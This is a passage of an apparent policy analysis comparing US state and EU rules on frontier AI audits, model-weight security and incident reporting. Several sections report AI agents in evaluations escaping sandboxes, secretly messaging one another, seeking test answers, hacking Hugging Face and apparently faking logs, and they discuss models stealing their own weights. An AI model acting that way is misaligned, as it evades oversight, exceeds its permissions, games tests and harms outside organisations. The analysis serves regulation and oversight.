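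The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that letting a company choose and pay its auditor can corrupt the audit, but weaker evidence about the best remedy, because the researchers changed several things at once. Illinois and California have adopted only two measures, a ban on payments that depend on the audit's result and rules against conflicts of interest. Neither state randomly assigns auditors, pools their fees, or has someone repeat a sample of their work. The Gujarat results give little reason to think the ban alone would be enough.

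AI audits also differ from chimney audits in ways that could make them more or less reliable. Engineers can measure the same chimney twice and compare the numbers, but "substantial compliance" is a matter of judgement, so a lenient auditor would be harder to catch. The market is also tiny. An auditor with four frontier developers as clients, each paying the same fee, would lose a quarter of that income if one left. On the other hand, AI audit reports will be public, and a large accounting firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small pollution consultancy.

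King argues that competition will make verifiers better, because no developer wants one with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. But he lists the qualities a customer would value, and a developer might well see a thorough verifier as a slow one. His better argument is that the Department of Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased or shoddy work. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813 and supports independent verification, makes the same point about work that "does not hold up in the field". For this threat to work, the government has to discover bad audits before a disaster reveals them. That requires something like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. For instance, a second team could re-examine two of every ten audits.

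Illinois could adopt pooled payment without a new funding system, because the state already charges large developers a share of the Act's running costs. The legislature could add audit fees to this charge and let the agency pick the auditors. Developers would object that the state was forcing them to show their secrets to firms they had no reason to trust. With only two or three qualified auditors, the agency would also have few to choose from at random. A developer could be allowed to reject an assigned auditor for a stated reason, such as work for a direct competitor, though it would still have less influence than it has now.

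### Expertise, secrets and paper compliance

A shortage of experts is a smaller problem for compliance audits than for tests of models. If ten large developers each needed a team of six people for three months a year, the work would take 180 person-months, equivalent to 15 people working full-time. Much of it, such as checking dates and approvals, resembles ordinary auditing. But each team needs at least a few people who can tell whether a developer ran a test properly, and many of those people work for the developers or recently did. King expects former engineers from the major AI companies to staff the new verification firms. AB 1405's 12-month rule would keep some of them from auditing their old employers, but after that they may still have friends there or own shares. Verification would need many more specialists, because almost every part of judging whether a framework is adequate requires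 technical knowledge.

Outside auditors also create a security risk, since a document describing a company's safeguards would be valuable to thieves and competitors. Illinois therefore lets developers restrict auditors' notes and copies, but this can damage the audit. An auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare a test log from March with a release decision in September, or to defend a critical finding against the company's lawyers. The restrictions may also conflict with California's rule that auditors keep their evidence for ten years, if one audit falls under both laws. The obvious compromise is to store the auditor's working papers on the developer's premises, sealed so that the developer can't change them and available if an official later questions the report.

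The hardest objection to compliance audits is that they can reward weak promises. An auditor can hardly fault a developer that, like OpenAI, says only that it "may" consult outside experts, so a yearly audit gives companies another reason to promise little. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by sending verifiers to the very largest companies and by letting the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, whereas Illinois has no such minimum.

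Even so, an auditor in Illinois can examine things that nobody outside the company could otherwise check. A developer might tell the public that it found no serious risk when its own testers recorded several, and the ban on misleading statements gives the auditor a reason to compare public claims with test records. The required assessment of internal controls also depends little on how ambitious the framework is. If the chief executive overruled the head of safety's objections to three releases without ever giving a reason, a competent auditor should ask how much power the head of safety had in practice.

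## Cybersecurity and the protection of model weights

Audits, evaluations and release reports concern a model that its developer controls. Someone who steals the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, can run the model elsewhere without the developer's filters, monitoring or incident reporting. If the AI Office later asks for a recall, the developer can withdraw its own service but not the stolen weights, which may have been copied many times by then.

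Stealing a model's weights lets a thief avoid the cost of training it, as the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report that draws on interviews with 32 experts. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running such a model cost an estimated $5 or less per million tokens of text. By early 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

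Weights are easier to guard than much of what a developer knows. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice, and most staff can use the model without access to the file that contains them. Training techniques are harder to contain because, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, someone can pass them on in a brief conversation. A law that protects weights therefore won't stop rivals from learning how to build a similar model, though they would still have to pay for the training.

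### The European duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". *Recital 115*, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website along with the article, extends this protection, where appropriate, to the model's entire lifecycle, so a half-trained model may need it too. A developer that rents its computers still has this duty.

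Commitment 6 in the safety chapter of the European Commission's Code of Practice supplies the detail. A signatory first sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers its defences must withstand. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company should expect given its models' current and expected capabilities. If a developer's next model may be able to find unknown flaws in well-defended systems, intelligence agencies will want it, and a goal that covers only criminals would be hard to justify.

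The signatory must then adopt measures from five classes:

- General security means the ordinary defences of a well-run company, such as multi-factor authentication, email filtering and regular software updates.
- Protection of unreleased weights includes a register of every device that holds a copy, alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption, and restricted access to data centres.
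- Controls on interfaces limit which people and programs can reach the weights and how much data can leave. The company must check these permissions at least every six months.
- Defences against insiders include background checks, staff training and a search for signs of tampering in the training data.
- Assurance means testing the other defences, for instance through outside reviews, mock attacks and rewards for people who report flaws.

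The Code treats the model itself as a possible insider threat, since the model might copy its own weights to another system or sabotage the company's work. Developers must therefore run models in sandboxes, which isolate a program from other systems.

A limit on outgoing data works because weights are much larger than ordinary output. If a connection is capped at one megabyte per second, a one-terabyte file would take more than 11 days to transfer, which gives the security team time to notice. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second, at roughly four bytes each. But RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

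Signatories can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, the listed defence against phishing is to filter suspicious attachments and links, but a company could instead give everyone who works with the weights an account that accepts no outside email. It would have to justify the substitution in its Model Report, which the AI Office normally receives without redactions. Signatories can also introduce their defences in stages as a model becomes more capable, so they needn't protect a small early version as heavily as the finished one.

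### RAND's five security levels

The Code lists kinds of defence but does not specify how strong they must be together. That combined strength is usually measured on RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of added defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, commercial security products |
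| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Central storage of weights, tightly restricted interfaces, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
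| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states | Storage with no outside connection except for production use, eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the defences of the levels below it. The same intelligence agency can be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. A leading state can mount SL4 operations more than 100 times a year, but it reserves SL5 operations for a handful of targets. A company at SL2 may be well protected against outsiders but have little defence against an employee with a grudge, which RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

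RAND's experts largely agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 defences would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024. It describes its lists of defences as information for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

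### The level that the final Code left out

An earlier draft of the Code apparently required SL3. METR's first sample framework, based on the third draft, calls for security that meets at least the SL3 goals, with stricter requirements for riskier models. The final Code does not set a security level. It mentions RAND's report only in Measure 7.3, as an example of guidance a company can cite when explaining in its Model Report how its defences meet its Security Goal. METR's revised sample (METR, 2025) follows the final text and refers to threat actors.

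The change may matter less than it first appears, because the insiders and non-state outsiders in the final Code resemble RAND's SL3 attackers, and some of the listed measures come from the upper half of RAND's scale. RAND introduces 802.1X authentication, which checks a device before it joins the network, at SL3. At SL4 it adds periodic integrity tests for staff and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a processor is using it.

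A "non-state" attacker could be a teenager or a large criminal syndicate, and the final Code lets the company decide which to plan for. The AI Office can object to a weak goal, but without a fixed minimum it would be arguing about what "adequate" means. RAND itself warns that a very prescriptive framework can distract a company from its particular needs, and a list of defences from 2024 will become outdated. The Code could have avoided both problems by adopting RAND's description of SL3 attackers as a minimum, but not its list of measures.

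### Where developers stand in 2026

In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that leading developers' actual security levels are not public and can give only an estimate. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article by Attack Surface AI, estimates that frontier companies are broadly at SL3, which means they could resist criminals and insiders but not well-resourced states. The companies have not certified that they meet this level.

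The companies say more about what they plan to do. According to AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks their safety policies, Google DeepMind's framework recommends levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on a model's capabilities. It reserves SL4 for a time when AI research can proceed with almost no human involvement. These recommendations are for future models and don't show what protects the current ones. Anthropic claims to have already implemented its own standard, ASL-3, which it says should leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal weights. "Most attackers" presumably doesn't include the most capable states. AI Lab Watch's comparison is undated, and either company may have changed its policy since.

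Smaller developers also make plans to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies, including Magic, Naver and Cohere, and finds that weight security is a subject their policies share. Outsiders can't tell from this how strong any company's defences are.

An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 gives some reason to doubt the more optimistic estimates. Attack Surface AI reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group apparently used the model without obtaining its weights, which is much less serious than stealing them, because a company can cut off a user but can't retrieve a copied file. But RAND's SL3 requires a company's suppliers to be as secure as the company itself, and this contractor evidently wasn't secure enough.

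Nobody claims to have reached SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, on the present path AI will probably automate much of AI research before any developer reaches SL5. The task force wants American laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements intended to make this possible by 2028 or 2029. Construction and hardware account for most of the wait. Requiring SL5 today would in effect ban the model, but a regulator could reasonably ask a developer whether its next data centre will allow for SL5.

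### What the states require

The American state laws require a large developer to describe its security but set no minimum standard. California's SB 53 includes weight security among the ten topics in a safety framework. Mayer Brown (2025) summarises it as cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by people inside or outside the company. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, the Illinois act closely mirrors California's and New York's, and none of the three requires the developer to say which attackers it is defending against.

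Developers may redact their frameworks on cybersecurity grounds, so readers of the published version may not see that a defence is weak. The AI Office can read the full account, as can an Illinois auditor from 2028.

The federal FRONTIER Act bill includes a power to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could presumably be used to set a minimum standard for weight security. Digital Policy Alert's *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* classifies the bill as cybersecurity regulation.

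### One weak practice under four laws

A developer with $700 million in revenue might let 30 researchers keep encrypted but untracked copies of its newest model on their work laptops. This is plausible, since the speaker in *Security* says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops. The practice would fail even SL2, which allows weights only on servers.

What happens next in the American states depends on the developer's framework, which might allow copies of the weights on approved laptops or promise that the weights never leave the company's servers.

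| Law | The framework allows copies on laptops | The framework promises servers only |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Probably inadequate, because nobody keeps a register of the copies | Inadequate for the same reason, and the company has misinformed the AI Office |
| California | Probably lawful | Breach of the framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million |
| New York | Probably lawful, if the description is detailed enough | Breach, with a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
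| Illinois, from 2028 | Probably lawful, though an auditor may criticise the company's internal controls | Breach, which the auditor should report, with the same maximum for a first violation |

In the EU, the developer could try to defend the laptops as an alternative measure, but it would have to show that it can still account for every copy, which it can't do. The AI Office would probably ask the developer to change the practice before considering a fine, which could reach 3% of turnover ($21 million).

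If the developer's revenue were only $40 million, none of the three states would require it to have a framework, so the laptops would not break any of these rules. It might still have to report a theft as an incident, and its duty in the EU would be the same.

### Size and the cloud

Much security work costs about the same whatever a company's size. To have one person watching for alarms at all times, a company must cover 168 hours a week, which takes at least four full-time employees, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Five people are one in twelve of the staff at a 60-person start-up and fewer than one in a thousand at a company of 6,000. The outside reviews that the Code requires when a company lacks in-house expertise will also fall mostly on smaller developers.

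A small company can rent much of the security it needs. RAND notes that organisations gain many protections by using a modern cloud provider, and advises those with modest security budgets to rely on existing products because home-made ones tend to introduce new flaws. The cloud provider can supply guards and locked data centres, but the company itself still has to decide which employees may read the weights, check their backgrounds, and notice if a researcher starts copying files at night.

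Renting also makes the provider's staff possible insider threats. Confidential computing would reduce that risk by making the weights difficult to read, even for someone who runs the machines. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported it as the next step, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use. At SL4 and above, a developer may need changes to the data centre itself, which a start-up renting a small part of one has little power to obtain.

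Small companies have one advantage in protecting model weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unrealistic. A start-up with 20 researchers already meets the strict standard, but a large laboratory might have to reorganise its work to do so.

Commitment 6 contains no special relief for small companies, though they may give less detail about their security in the Model Report. This is right in terms of risk, and they can still use permitted alternatives to reach the same objective more cheaply. The exemption for models weaker than one already available for download also helps them. A start-up's first large model may well qualify, and the company then needn't meet the commitment until it has a model that matches the best one available for download.

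### When the developer publishes the weights

Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can get them without stealing them, and RAND sees no value in securing particular copies after that. Commitment 6 ends once the weights are publicly available for download or the company has securely deleted them. The state laws similarly cover only unreleased weights. Until publication, an open-weight developer has the same security duties as any other, and a theft could put the model into circulation before the developer has finished testing it.

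Publishing weights does not exempt a systemic-risk model from the AI Act's other duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements, but Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* shows that this exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models.

For these developers, the decision whether to publish replaces security as the main safeguard. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and its safety measures must suit the way it distributes the model. For open weights, those measures must account for users who retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer must also consider that a later recall would achieve little. One precaution in the Code is to offer the model through an API before releasing the weights, so the developer can discover problems while it can still withdraw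 access.

If a company releases the weights of a very capable model, every weaker closed model becomes exempt from Commitment 6, including its competitors' models. This makes sense for theft, since a criminal could download the better model instead. The meaning of "weaker" is less clear when a closed model is worse at most tasks but better at biology. A cautious developer would claim the exemption only if its model were worse in every capability that matters to systemic risk.

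The exemption makes less sense for sabotage. It removes the whole commitment, including checking training data for tampering, yet a sabotaged model with millions of users is dangerous even if a better one is free to download. Article 55(1)(d) has no such exemption, so a provider that relied on the Code's exemption could still have to show that its security was adequate.

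## Incident reports, internal use and whistleblowers

If thieves copy a frontier model's weights, SB 53 requires the developer to tell California only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report "critical safety incidents", which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, resulting in death or bodily injury
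- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a Lawfare article by Arnold and Llerena (2026), says that New York and Illinois define the term identically. Only the deception clause can require a developer to report before anyone is harmed.

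This also weakens the states' emergency rule, which gives a developer 24 hours to alert a suitable authority when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. If a terrorist group steals a model that can help design a pathogen, the danger may be imminent, but the theft isn't a critical safety incident until it injures someone. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply before then, though any sensible company would call the police anyway.

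Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death from a weapon that a model helped to design would count under this definition, but in the American states it would count only if it also involved stolen weights or loss of control. The Code of Practice also sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, including cyberattacks and the theft of its weights.

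### Deadlines, recipients and confidentiality

| Regime and event | Deadline | What starts the clock | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) |
| New York, critical safety incident | 72 hours | A determination that it occurred, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services |
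| Illinois, critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | The state's emergency management agency and attorney general |
| All three states, critical safety incident with imminent risk to life or of serious injury | 24 hours | Discovery of the risk | A suitable authority, such as the police |
| EU Code, serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
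| EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, death | 10 days | Same | Same |
| EU Code, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | Same | Same |

An engineer might find signs in the logs that a model has hidden its activity, and the company's lawyers might then take two weeks to decide that this qualifies as an incident. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the lawyers decided. That argument is much harder to make under New York's wording, reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, because the logs may already support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. National Law Review describes a similar test in Illinois.

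The first report need not contain much. California requires four basic facts and makes later amendments optional. Signatories of the European Code must send updates at least every four weeks while an incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The public sees very little of these incident reports because California exempts them from public-records requests. According to CalMatters (2025), the state will instead share them with legislators and the governor, possibly after redacting what companies call trade secrets. Under SB 53, the state may also pass reports to the federal government and appropriate state agencies. From 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that readers may be able to guess which company had an incident, so the report may not be able to safely include much.

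### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. (An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task by itself.) OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that none of its models had solved. The company had turned off some of the usual safeguards and put the agents in sandboxes without internet access.

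The agents found flaws in the service that supplied software to the sandboxes. They used the service as a message board and to reach the internet, where some began looking for the answers to the test. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. Over the next few days, the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the platform, gained administrator-level control of some of its systems and took a limited amount of private data. According to Mission Local, which cites METR's independent investigation, about 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack.

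Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected it to its own tests on 20 July and disclosed its involvement the next day. An internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and getting forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand its significance.

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

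Of the three state laws, only California's was in force. The agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but no one suffered bodily injury, so neither the weights clause nor the loss-of-control clause applied. The attack resembled the conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, since models evading their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But the known damage was far below the definition's $1 billion threshold.

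That leaves the deception clause. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning the deception, and ExploitGym tests hacking. Arnold and Llerena also consider the deception element arguably met.

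They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because in July nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR published better evidence in late August. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, had told legislators on 10 August, more than two weeks before METR's report, that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

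The hardest element to satisfy is materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena argue that an incident with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm the statute describes. However, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and a model that hacks a real company without being instructed to is better evidence of danger than most laboratory tests. Once METR's findings were public, a reasonable official could have decided either way. But the developer decides first whether to report, and with a definition this uncertain it will usually find a respectable argument against reporting.

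OpenAI's account mentions no filing with California. According to KQED, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not say which ones. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the incident fell outside California's rules and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

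New York and Illinois would have applied the same definition. If the break-in had qualified and the reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 23 July to report it in those two states and until 4 August in California. A regulator could argue that the period started earlier, because the internal team had seen some of the warning signs in May. None of the statutes specifies whose knowledge inside a company starts the reporting period.

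Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. The deception clause fits these cases even less well. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that Anthropic's testing partner had given the model real internet access by mistake. If so, Claude did not have to deceive its developer to get out, and the break-ins probably required no state report.

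### The Commission's questions

Europe's five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches fits the Hugging Face attack much better, and would have given OpenAI until 25 July. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes a Commission official saying both companies informed the Commission before the incidents became public, so OpenAI apparently met this deadline easily.

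It is less clear that the duty applied. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think the AI Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told the site that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this view, if two companies made the same mistake, only the one whose model reached Europe would have to report it. The case for reporting is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part in the attack, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe.

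On Friday 6 November 2026, the Commission sent both companies further questions, as Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, which occurred in Europe and which models were responsible. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that it asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

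Virkkunen confirmed that both companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said this was partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A broader legal definition would not fix that. Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did, and OpenAI admits it wasn't using its monitors to check the agents' written reasoning in those evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

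Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings in December or January. Its unnamed sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has confirmed only that it is reviewing the companies' answers. The Hugging Face break-in took place before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and OpenAI's lawyers would surely raise this as an objection.

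### Summaries of internal use

OpenAI had no plans to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have had an American release report. SB 53 still covers such models, because it requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its frontier models. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells Cal OES in writing.

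Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should care about unreleased models because developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and often use more capable versions in-house than the public can buy, sometimes with fewer safeguards. In its investigation, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym evaluations with ChatGPT's ordinary safeguards (its instructions and surrounding software) and found that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

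Quarterly summaries are too infrequent to serve as warnings. A developer that sent summaries on 1 July and 1 October 2026 would have told the state about a mid-July attack ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed it publicly. The summaries are more useful for showing gradual changes. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had increased over a training run that contributed to the model. A regulator who had read about that increase in June could have asked how the company planned to contain it.

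But OpenAI discovered the pattern only when it looked back after the attack, and a developer has to summarise only the assessments it makes. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a reporting duty, without minimum requirements for the assessments, gives companies a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones. Large developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they assess internal risks, but the states set no minimum there either.

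Cal OES must limit access to reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them. SB 53 expressly lets the state pass incident reports and employees' reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but this provision doesn't mention reports on internal use. The omission is odd because these reports may be the most relevant to national security, and a state emergency office has little power to act on them by itself. Secrecy encourages developers to be frank, but the state could share serious findings with a few federal officials and still preserve most of that secrecy.

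### Protection for employees who speak up

If a company misses a danger or decides not to report it, an employee may be the only person who can tell the government. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to retaliate against "covered employees" who report a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids developers to use contracts to prevent these reports. Employees may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate.

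Covered employees are those whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a safety researcher, but perhaps not an engineer who maintains the software service the agents exploited. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. If the Hugging Face attack was not reportable, keeping quiet about it didn't break SB 53, so an engineer outside the covered group who disclosed the attack might not have been reporting a violation.

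California's remedies for whistleblowers are fairly strong. If a covered employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that employees can sue under these rules, although private individuals can't sue under the rest of the act. These protections matter most at small frontier developers, which face no state penalty for failing to report an incident but are barred from retaliating against an employee who reveals it.

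A large developer must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. It has to update the employee every month on its investigation and share the disclosures every quarter with its directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. A small company doesn't have to provide such a channel, and in a team of 20, colleagues might soon work out who made an anonymous complaint.

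Illinois also bans retaliation against covered employees and requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel. New York's act has no equivalent. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier* lists this among the main remaining differences from California. New York's general labour law still protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

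The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects a much broader group than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. But it concerns breaches of EU law, so a worker who reports a danger in an untested model may first have to argue that the AI Act applied to that model. Under the Code, companies with a healthy risk culture remind staff of their whistleblower policy every year and don't retaliate against people who report systemic risks to the authorities.

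### Too few reports or too many

California has not published any figures on incident reports. The first yearly report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A low total would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that models are causing few incidents, that developers aren't noticing them, or that most of what developers notice falls outside the definition. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date" whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

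A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit is necessary. METR has found that models routinely try to cheat on its hardest tasks, and a law that required a report of every attempt would overwhelm the agency with trivial cases. In a November report for the Carnegie Endowment on implementing SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues treat the sorting of incident information as one of California's main design choices. They expect serious incidents to become more frequent and conclude that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about them.

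The risk of overloading the agency is easy to exaggerate while there are so few developers. Suppose ten companies each reported 30 incidents a year under a broader definition. If an analyst spent half a day on each report and another two working weeks on each of the one in ten that were followed up, the work would take 450 working days a year, or about two full-time employees. Finding two people who understand frontier models would be harder than paying them, but a state that regulates these companies needs such people anyway.

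A better definition would include any unauthorised access by a model to a system outside its developer's control. The attack on Hugging Face and the three incidents at Anthropic would clearly qualify, without anyone first having to decide whether a model had been deceptive. Theft of weights should also count, even if nobody is injured. Arnold and Llerena suggest ways to limit the reporting burden, such as a simple initial notice with details later, and periodic or combined reports for less urgent events. They would also give agencies the power to investigate and to adjust the definition as the technology changes.

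OpenAI has asked for part of this. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed that SB 53 require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Monitoring would address Virkkunen's complaint that companies don't always know what their agents are doing. OpenAI also called for stronger cybersecurity to stop models from bypassing their own developer's security controls, as OpenAI's agents did again in the week after the Hugging Face attack. But neither quoted proposal would require developers to report such incidents to the state.

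## Disclosure duties compared with substantive safety standards

None of the three American state laws sets a level of danger at which a developer must hold a model back. Large developers must write down how they handle severe risks, publish the document and follow it. Earlier bills in California and New York went further, and so do the EU's rules and the federal FRONTIER Act bill. The duties in these texts come in four strengths:

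- *Publication*: publish what you do.
- *Compliance*: do what you published.
- *Adequacy*: have a plan that is good enough.
- *Release limit*: do not release a model that is too dangerous.

Suppose a developer's framework allows it to release any model that takes over a simulated water utility in fewer than half of its attempts. A new model succeeds in 4 attempts out of 10. Under a publication duty, the developer must disclose its limit and perhaps the result. A compliance duty would not prevent this release, but would forbid it if the model had succeeded in 6 attempts. Under an adequacy duty, a regulator or court could object that 50% is far too high a limit for attacks on water supplies. A release limit applies to the model itself, so it would forbid release if a 40% success rate is too dangerous even with the developer's safeguards, regardless of how good the developer's documentation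 is.

### What each text requires

| Text | Operative words | Strength of duty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | "implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework | Publication and compliance |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Close to California's | Publication and compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Penalties for a developer that "fails to comply" with its framework | Publication and compliance, with an outside audit from 2028 |
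| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | "take reasonable care"; no release if there is "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm | All four |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | No release that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | All four |
| EU AI Act | "assess and mitigate" systemic risks | Adequacy |
| EU Code of Practice | Proceed only if the risks are "acceptable" | Adequacy, and a release limit that the developer applies to itself |
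| South Korea AI Basic Act | Identify, assess and mitigate risks (as reported) | Apparently adequacy |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation"; power to "suspend or restrict" a model | Publication and compliance; adequacy review for the very largest developers; release limit by government order |

The law firm Akerman loosely compares the Illinois act to federal securities law. The state makes developers disclose their practices and leaves the public and others to judge which models are good or bad. A company may sell very risky shares if it describes the risk honestly, and much the same is now true of frontier models in the three states.

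### Reasonable care and unreasonable risk

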